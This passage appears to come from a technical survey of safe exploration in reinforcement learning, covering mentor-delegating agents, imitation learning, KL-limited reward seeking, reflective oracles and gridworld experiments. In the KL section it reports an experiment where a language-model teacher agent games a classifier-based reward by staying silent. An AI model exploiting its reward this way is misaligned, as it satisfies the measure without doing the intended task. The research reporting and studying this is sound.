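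The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. When the agent delegates because its preferred action may be unsafe, some hypotheses with a weight of at least η imply that the mentor takes this action with probability above ε, while others with a weight of at least η imply that the mentor never takes it. Watching the mentor then yields information of order ηε on average. The agent starts with ln N to learn, so its expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). This is about 23,000 for the same numbers and ε = 0.1.

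With suitable choices of T and η, and γ close enough to 1, the normalised regret in every environment of the class is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here A is the number of actions, C is a constant, and τ measures how much value the agent can lose through a reversible mistake, averaged over the class. The typical number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

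The bound grows slightly faster than N^(3/2). For N = 10, ε = 0.1, two actions and τ = 1, the expression in brackets is about 55 million, so even if C were 1, the bound would be informative only when the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), exceeds about 55 million steps. Reducing the bound tenfold from there requires a horizon 10,000 times as long. Kosoy's corollary depends on the number of hypotheses and doesn't include the number of states, although Plaut and colleagues describe her bound as linear in the number of states.

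The Markov restriction makes this rate possible. In a finite Markov decision process, the optimal value of each state converges as γ tends to 1, so safe actions are clearly distinct from traps, and a reversible mistake causes only a bounded loss. In a general environment, recovery can take longer and longer as the agent ages, and then neither property is guaranteed. The bound also requires a finite class, and the designer has to set T and η for one particular γ.

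In return, the agent approaches optimal performance rather than just matching its mentor. In a slot machine where every arm is safe, a mentor who picks arms at random meets both conditions if ε is below 1/A. Kosoy's agent still learns which arm is best, whereas an agent that always delegated would do no better than random choice.

### When the same state never returns

If there are finitely many states, the agent can ask about each one until it knows what the mentor does there. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that may never see the same situation twice. They also avoid Bayesian inference, which they regard as intractable in complex environments.

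At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x, a point in n-dimensional space, and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a causes no catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. The agent never observes payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. The aim is for both the total regret and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks to tend to 0 as T grows.

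To learn from earlier answers, the agent needs an assumption called local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Copying the mentor's action from a similar case therefore loses at most L times the distance between the cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail when spots are compared by width, and one would need a representation that places these two far apart. The agent doesn't have to know L or the representation, but it must be able to tell how far a new input is from certain earlier ones.

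Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps, or never asks, can be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without violating local generalization.

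Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the agent can only guess there. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. The average risk per mistake is 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is about 0.001 per cent.

The positive result therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online prediction, where mistakes are never fatal. Either of two conditions is sufficient. The first is that the class has finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions) and the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. The second is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of prediction errors even if an adversary chooses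 the inputs. The sections violate both conditions because their number grows with T.

The algorithm trains a standard learner to predict the mentor's action by asking the mentor at random steps. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a stored input within distance r of the current one at which the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it with the current input.

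The learner limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can cost. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues uses about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). Apart from constants and logarithms, this gives

T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes × T^(−2/(2n+2)) per mistake = T^(−1/(2n+2)).

For n = 1 and T = 100 million steps, this gives 100 mistakes with a risk of 0.0001 each, a total risk of 0.01, and the agent asks random questions on 1 per cent of steps. For n = 10 and the same T, the total risk is 0.43 and the agent asks random questions on 43 per cent of steps. Reducing both to 1 per cent for n = 10 would require T = 10⁴⁴ steps.

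The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also collect high reward in a Markov decision process that never restarts. The 2025 paper proves that it can, even with infinitely many states, under the same kinds of assumptions. Both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. Regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have collected from the same starting state, so it includes all the reward the agent loses after a crash.

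The algorithm never sees payoffs, so its safety bound must hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses this by applying the bound to a payoff function chosen afterwards to represent transition probabilities. Roughly, the agent's path diverges harmfully from the mentor's with a probability of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), and a divergence can reduce total reward by up to T. Multiplying the two gives T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which has the same exponent as the regret bound Plaut and colleagues report.

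The algorithm ignores rewards, so it cannot learn that an action is better than the mentor's. Kosoy's agent can improve on its mentor, but it needs a mentor who sometimes acts optimally.

### A coin in the wrong place

This approach depends on the agent noticing that a situation is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained agents can do this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels, where the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall.

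The mentor was a second agent, trained on the test levels, that chose the first agent's next action whenever asked. A run earned 10 points if the first agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise, and each experiment covered 1,000 levels. Trinh and colleagues compared the methods at equal rates of asking for help because they had no general way to value the mentor's time.

Five methods made the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure of its action, for example when its most probable action had a low probability. All five improved on the agent without help, but they made it ask mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Two other methods made the agent ask when an observation was unusual, judged from either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. They did somewhat better than the first five. Asking at random clearly beat the first five and did about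 as well as these two.

Trinh and colleagues showed that better asking was possible by training two further policies on the test levels just to decide when to ask. Both did far better than asking at random. The policy given the raw image asked on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the first agent's internal representation asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. This second policy had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

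Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin, because running to the right had always been enough. For such an agent, a level with a misplaced coin may look entirely familiar. In terms of local generalization, two situations that require different actions can then be almost no distance apart, so the distance check wouldn't catch the mistake. The experiment doesn't test irreversible harm, though, because missing a coin affects only one run. The agent also didn't learn from the mentor's answers.

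### Imitating only what every plausible model allows

An agent can also avoid traps by imitating a safe mentor, without modelling the environment. But one wrong action may lead to situations the mentor would never have entered, where the agent has no examples to follow. Earlier theory dealt with this by letting the environment restart. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) allows any environment and never resets it. The mentor's policy may depend on the whole history and on chance, but it must belong to a countable class of policies that the agent considers.

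The agent ranks the possible mentor policies by posterior weight. It keeps each policy whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept policies assigns to that action, and it asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose one policy brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, while another brakes with probability 0.6 and swerves with probability 0.4. The agent brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If it also takes seriously a policy that always brakes, it never swerves on its own and asks with probability 0.4.

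If the mentor's true policy has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w, the agent always takes it seriously. In that case the agent never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the mentor would. The expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

so these probabilities tend to 0. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the agent omits the true policy at some point with a probability of at most 1 per cent, but the bound on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

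In a toy example, the agent did far better than that. It recommended restaurants to three clients, each of whom would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The class contained 531,441 possible mentor policies, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help about 487 times per run, on roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in control remains unlikely with the imitator, provided that the environment reacts only to the actions and not to who chose them. With the same α and w and only 1,000 steps, however, their bound is below 1 only if the event's probability under the mentor is below about e^(−17,000,000), so in practice the guarantee is useful for things the mentor would never do.

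### Seeking reward close to an imitator

An agent that only imitates its mentor does no better than the mentor. To get more reward without unfamiliar behaviour, a designer can let an agent maximise reward while limiting its divergence from a trusted policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the agent's policy and the trusted policy give to the agent's actions. If a sequence of actions has probability p under the trusted policy, the agent can take it with certainty only if the KL limit is at least ln(1/p). Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers use such a limit when they train language models with reinforcement learning.

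But the designer usually has only a learned imitation of the trusted policy. Suppose the mentor never pulls a lever, but the imitator pulls it with probability 0.01 because a finite amount of data can't rule out that the mentor would. The imitator is still close to the mentor by the measure that imitation learning minimises. An agent that also pulls the lever with probability 0.01 has a KL divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite one from the mentor.

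Cohen and colleagues show that this problem is severe for a Bayesian imitator with a universal prior. Let E be an event that hasn't happened before. For each hypothesis about the mentor, there is a second that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. If the second hypothesis needs a program Δ bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^Δ. Data from before E can't change this ratio, because the two hypotheses agree until then. An agent with a KL budget of about Δ bits can therefore switch to a nearly reward-maximising policy after E and follow it for the rest of its life.

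The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent avoid new events because they can't rule out a hypothesis in which things go wrong afterwards. Here the same kind of hypothesis allows the agent to do what the mentor never would. More training data hardly helps, because there is always some fairly simple event that has not yet happened. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

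Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher and received more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The base model played the student and also served as the imitator. With a KL budget of 20 nats (natural units of information) for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model also predicted more silence.

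With a budget of 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. But that budget is large enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 per cent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 per cent. The experiment supports the claim that imitators allow for simple behaviour that people don't show. It doesn't test the theory's assumption that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, and the harm was minor.

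Their remedy is to measure the divergence from the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as that imitator treats the true mentor policy as plausible, it gives every action at most the probability that the mentor does. Any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from the mentor, so a finite limit on the first also limits the second and rules out any action the mentor never takes.

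Sometimes no policy stays within the budget, and the agent has to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the proposal because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a first step, but are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

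### What the mentor has to be good at

The approaches differ in what they require of the mentor and in what happens if the mentor has a small probability p of taking a fatal action. The last column shows what each algorithm would permit in that case, even where the theorem's assumptions rule out such a mentor.

| Agent | What the mentor must do | If the mentor may take a fatal action |
|---|---|---|
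| Delegative agent | Avoid all traps and sometimes act optimally, in every state | The agent treats the action as safe |
| Agent that asks in unfamiliar states | Follow one fixed policy from a learnable class, as safely as the agent should act | The agent may copy the action in similar states |
| Pessimistic imitator | Act safely | The agent takes the action on its own with probability at most p |
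| Reward-seeker near the pessimistic imitator | Act safely, with any fatal action far rarer than the KL budget allows for | The agent may make the action certain if the budget is at least ln(1/p) |

The delegative agent needs a mentor who sometimes takes the optimal action. A driver who stops whenever in doubt might not qualify, since they may avoid every crash but never take the best action in heavy traffic. The other agents in the table can learn from such a driver, although the two that only imitate will be just as slow. Mentee doesn't need a nearly optimal mentor, and the Golden Handcuffs agent mainly needs one who knows a safe action.

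Unlike an overseer who blocks the agent's actions, these mentors don't have to recognise danger in someone else's plan. But the overseer doesn't need to be able to do the task.

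## Assumptions the guarantees share, and experiments that compare the agents

Nearly every theorem about these agents assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment, or the mentor's true policy, belongs to the class the agent considers. Without this assumption, an agent can become almost certain of something false and lose reward forever. The safety theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent does not assume realizability.

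### When the truth is outside the class

Suppose that at every step an agent can either guess how a coin will land, for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or pass for a reward of 0.6. It sees the result either way. The coin is fair, so guessing earns 0.5 on average and the best policy is always to pass. But the agent's model class contains only two coins, which land heads with probability 0.75 and 0.25, and the agent starts with equal weight on each.

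Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If the agent has seen one more head than tails, the first coin has a weight of 0.75, and guessing heads seems to be worth 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. The agent therefore passes only when the numbers of heads and tails are equal, which happens about 80 times in the first 10,000 tosses. By then the two counts typically differ by about 100, so the odds in favour of one false hypothesis are about 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. The agent expects 0.75 per step and receives 0.5. More data doesn't help, because a fair coin's counts keep returning to equality, and the agent sometimes switches from one false hypothesis to the other.

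Other agents do no better. Thompson sampling always guesses, since guessing is optimal for both coins in the class. An optimistic agent with a threshold of 0.01 removes one coin from the class when the counts of heads and tails differ by five, which takes 25 tosses on average. It then guesses the same side forever.

Adding the fair coin to the class with a weight of only 0.001 would solve the problem, since it would typically have most of the weight after a hundred tosses. This is a good reason to use very large classes. But each hypothesis is a complete description of the environment, and the real world may not match any description the agent can represent.

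Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian decision theory tries to do without complete descriptions. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a closed convex set K of probability distributions, and the value of a policy is its worst value in the set:

V(π, K) = min over ν in K of V(π, ν).

The true environment only has to be in the set. For example, K could contain every environment in which the probability of heads stays between 0.25 and 0.75, even if it changes from toss to toss. In the worst case, guessing heads or tails is worth 0.25 and guessing at random is worth 0.5, so the agent passes.

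An agent that considers several such sets can learn which of them to rely on. Suppose each of N hypotheses gives only a minimum reward for each arm of a slot machine. At each step, the agent finds the hypothesis with the highest minimum for any arm, pulls that arm, and deletes the hypothesis if the reward is below that minimum. If one hypothesis is correct and its best arm always gives at least g, the agent receives less than g at most N − 1 times. Its regret relative to g is therefore at most N − 1, however long it runs and however the rewards vary above their minimums. The benchmark is weaker, though, because g may be far below what an agent with full knowledge could get.

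### Other learners in the environment

In a computable world, the class of all computable environments contains the true environment, but a Bayes-optimal agent for that class is not computable. If two such agents meet, each faces an environment that its own class doesn't contain. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. Two agents can't both meet this requirement when each is part of the other's environment.

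Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian players of a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each gives positive prior weight to the other's actual policy. They called this weight a grain of truth. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

Small classes can meet the condition. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about such opponents is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it, because an agent that has defected might try to restore cooperation.

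Adding the missing policy doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the addition changes the other player's beliefs and therefore its best response, which may again lie outside the class. The players need a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct such a class with a reflective oracle, which programs can query about the behaviour of other programs. Given a program T, an input x and a number p, the oracle returns whether T outputs 1 on x with probability above p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. T can also call the oracle.

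Random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Some programs never produce an output, and for these the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. The class then consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. It includes every computable environment, and also environments that contain Bayes-optimal agents for the class. To choose between actions α and β, such an agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

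(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, both actions are optimal and the oracle's answer breaks the tie.

For each agent, the others are part of the environment. This environment belongs to the class, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean learns to respond to the others almost optimally. If all the agents are like this, then for every ε > 0 the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of its best response tends to 1. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, and the agents don't have to know the game or even that other agents exist.

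Bayes-optimal agents can fail under the same conditions. In matching pennies, one player wins if two pennies show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. With dogmatic priors, the first player may repeat heads, heads, tails forever while the second always shows heads. The first then wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third, although either could win every round by adapting to the other.

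An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers may not learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, show that Bayesian players do converge in a repeated game that they know. Each player's belief about its opponents is a mixture that gives positive weight to every policy computable with the oracle. With probability 1, their play eventually stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper suggested this result without constructing the class of policies, and claimed that the players must know that their opponents are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the players don't need to know this.

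In matching pennies, very short-sighted players of this kind end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. This is surprising because a Bayesian player has a reason to randomise only if both actions have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that convergence fails if a small random real number changes each payoff, because such ties then have probability 0. The new result avoids this problem because its class is countable and excludes arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle can also make the two values exactly equal, as the equilibrium requires, because it is free to complete programs that never halt.

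For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues rely on Thompson sampling, as the 2016 paper did. They also require prior weights that sum to 1 and that a program can calculate to any desired precision. The usual weights based on program length sum to less than 1, so an agent using them would sometimes fail to draw any environment. All the players must also share one oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

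### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in the world it predicts. Their embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, including its own future actions, so what it does can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. An ordinary agent defects because its choice has no effect on the copy's. An embedded agent expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about its similarity to others. Convergence to an equilibrium based on the true similarities requires further conditions.

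The grain of truth can come from reflective oracles or from a new oracle that answers questions about a single universal mixture of programs, which can themselves consult it. The new oracle doesn't assign arbitrary outputs the probability lost to programs that never halt. But it requires all the agents to have the same prior, and each agent may consult it only a limited number of times per action. The agents can therefore plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas reflective oracles allow planning over an infinite horizon.

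### What a program can approximate

AIXI's usual class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. According to Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, optimal policies for such environments are in general not limit computable, meaning that no program can produce guesses that always eventually settle on the right action. For the class based on a reflective oracle, optimal policies and Thompson sampling can be limit computable, because at least one reflective oracle is limit computable.

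At stage k, the algorithm that approximates this oracle considers only the first k questions, runs each program for k steps, and restricts the answer probabilities to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It looks for a consistent set of answers that extends the one from the previous stage, and backtracks if there is none. Every answer eventually converges, but nobody can tell how close it is to its limit. The search is also infeasible in practice, since ten questions already have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers.

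### Measuring how much is left to explore

A finite experiment can't show whether an agent is asymptotically optimal. It can show how much the agent still has to learn in order to act well, which is what Leike's exploration potential measures. For a Bayesian agent with mixture ξ, it is

EP(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · |V⋆(ν, h) − V(π_ν, ξ, h)|,

where π_ν is an optimal policy for ν. Each term compares what π_ν would earn in ν with what the agent expects it to earn. The agent can calculate this quantity without knowing the true environment.

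In the two-arm example, arm A gives a reward of 0.5, and the untried arm B gives either 1, with probability 0.05, or 0. If B gives 1, always pulling it has value 1, but the agent expects only 0.05. This contributes 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to the exploration potential. The environment where B gives 0 contributes nothing, because A is the better arm there and the agent already knows its reward. One pull of B reduces the exploration potential to 0.

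To see why a low exploration potential is sufficient for good decisions, let μ be the true environment and π_B the Bayes-optimal policy. The sum contains a term for μ, so the agent misjudges the value of π_μ by at most EP(h)/w(μ | h). Since π_B is at least as good as π_μ under the mixture,

V⋆(μ, h) − V(π_B, μ, h) ≤ V⋆(ξ, h) − V(π_B, μ, h) + EP(h)/w(μ | h).

If the agent follows π_B, the difference on the right tends to 0, because the agent learns to predict the value of its own policy. The last term tends to 0 if the exploration potential does. An agent can therefore explore until its exploration potential is low, and then gradually switch to π_B.

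The converse needs an extra condition. Suppose arms A and B both pay 0.5 in one environment. In another, A still pays 0.5 but B pays 0.3. An agent that always pulls A is optimal in both. But if one chooses "always pull B" as the optimal policy for the first environment, then with equal weights the exploration potential stays at 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.05 forever. *Exploration Potential* therefore proves necessity only for environments with a strongly unique optimal policy, meaning roughly that no substantially different policy comes arbitrarily close to the optimum.

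An agent that maximises information gain ignores reward, so it can lose a lot of it. Suppose three arms have normally distributed rewards with means of 0.6, 0.5 and −1, and each pull provides the same amount of information. The agent's pulls of the third arm grow in proportion to time, although logarithmic growth would be enough to rule the arm out.

Leike tested exploration potential on a slot machine whose four arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The agents needed about 20 to 80 steps to distinguish the two best arms reliably. Thompson sampling kept exploring throughout, as did an agent that pulled the arms in turn. An agent that usually pulled the apparent best arm but sometimes chose at random also kept exploring, though less effectively. An optimistic algorithm that knew in advance how long the experiment would last stopped exploring around step 700. Exploration potential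 hardly fell for an agent that always pulled the best arm. That agent is optimal on this machine but would fail on one where another arm is best.

Leike also tried an agent that always takes the action expected to reduce exploration potential the most. After 10,000 steps it had lower average regret than UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm, but it didn't beat Thompson sampling or the optimistic algorithm that knew the length of the experiment. Leike expects this agent to do poorly in more complex environments, where exploring and collecting reward often require different actions. The experiments illustrate the measure but don't test the theorem, because the possible payout probabilities form a continuum, so each environment has a weight of 0, and the theorem's bound divides by that weight.

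### The agents in a grid

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared several of the agents in simulated mazes. An agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and can move in four directions or stand still. It can tell only which of the four neighbouring cells are walls. It loses 1 point for stepping on an empty cell and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser, which looks like an empty cell, gives 100 points with a fixed probability at each step. In most tests, the grid was 10 × 10 and had one dispenser with a probability of 0.75, so an agent that found it and stayed there earned 75 points per step on average.

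A list of all possible mazes would be far too long. With only two kinds of cell, a 6 × 6 grid already has 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, arrangements. Aslanides and colleagues used two smaller models:

- In the location model, the agent knows the maze and the payout probability but not where the dispenser is, which leaves 100 hypotheses on a 10 × 10 grid.
- In the Dirichlet model, the agent has separate beliefs about each cell and has to learn the layout, the number of dispensers and how often they pay.

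The agents planned with Monte Carlo tree search. To decide which action a to simulate next after a history h, the planner adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action:

√2 · √(ln T(h) / T(ha)),

where T counts how often the simulations have reached a history. After 100 simulations, an action tried 5 times gets a bonus of about 1.36, and one tried 60 times gets about 0.39. The planner is thus optimistic about neglected actions even if the agent itself isn't.

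As in the later tests of Inq, the agents ran 600 simulations per decision and looked only six steps ahead. Each decision with the location model could still take on the order of 1.8 million operations (600 × 6 × 100 × 5). All the agents started with uniform priors, and Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

The Bayes-optimal agent earned significantly more with the Dirichlet model, although it began with less knowledge. It had more to learn, so it explored more. With either model, it practically stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one 20 × 20 maze, it settled for a poor dispenser and never found a better one, which is the kind of failure the theory predicts.

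Aslanides and colleagues also tested two entropy-seeking agents and one that sought only information gain. With the location model, the entropy-seekers stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because its random payouts were the only remaining source of surprise. The information-seeker had nothing left to learn and wandered at random. With the Dirichlet model, the information-seeker explored far more than the entropy-seekers. In one run it had found the dispenser by step 36, ignored it, and had explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

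Thompson sampling usually earned less reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, despite its better guarantee. With the location model, it walked to the cell where the sampled environment placed the dispenser and waited there for a whole planning period. This wastes time, since a real dispenser has only a 1.6 per cent chance of giving no reward three steps in a row. The sampled location was also sometimes beyond the planner's reach, as in the tests of Inq.

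But this ranking depends partly on how computing power is allocated. Thompson sampling plans with one environment at a time, so its simulations take less computation. When Aslanides and colleagues gave both agents 100 milliseconds per decision and a horizon of ten steps, the gap narrowed. The experiment therefore compares combinations of agent and planner, and is only weak evidence of which agent would do better with perfect planning.

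They also tested an agent that acts on the simplest hypothesis consistent with its observations. Since all the hypotheses in the location model are about equally complex, they numbered the cells row by row from the top left corner and treated lower numbers as simpler. With a dispenser that always gave a reward, this agent clearly beat the Bayes-optimal agent with a uniform prior. It did better because the numbering happened to favour cells near the start, so it checked those first, while the Bayesian agent often went deep into the maze before it had searched them all.

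BayesExp doesn't appear in these comparisons, only in the later tests of Inq and Mentee on similar grids. The grids show how an agent can go wrong, for instance by giving up exploration early or becoming attracted to noise. But the agents' models were designed for these grids, so the experiments can't show what happens when realizability fails. The mazes in the 2017 tests also contained no traps, so an agent could lose points by exploring but could always recover.
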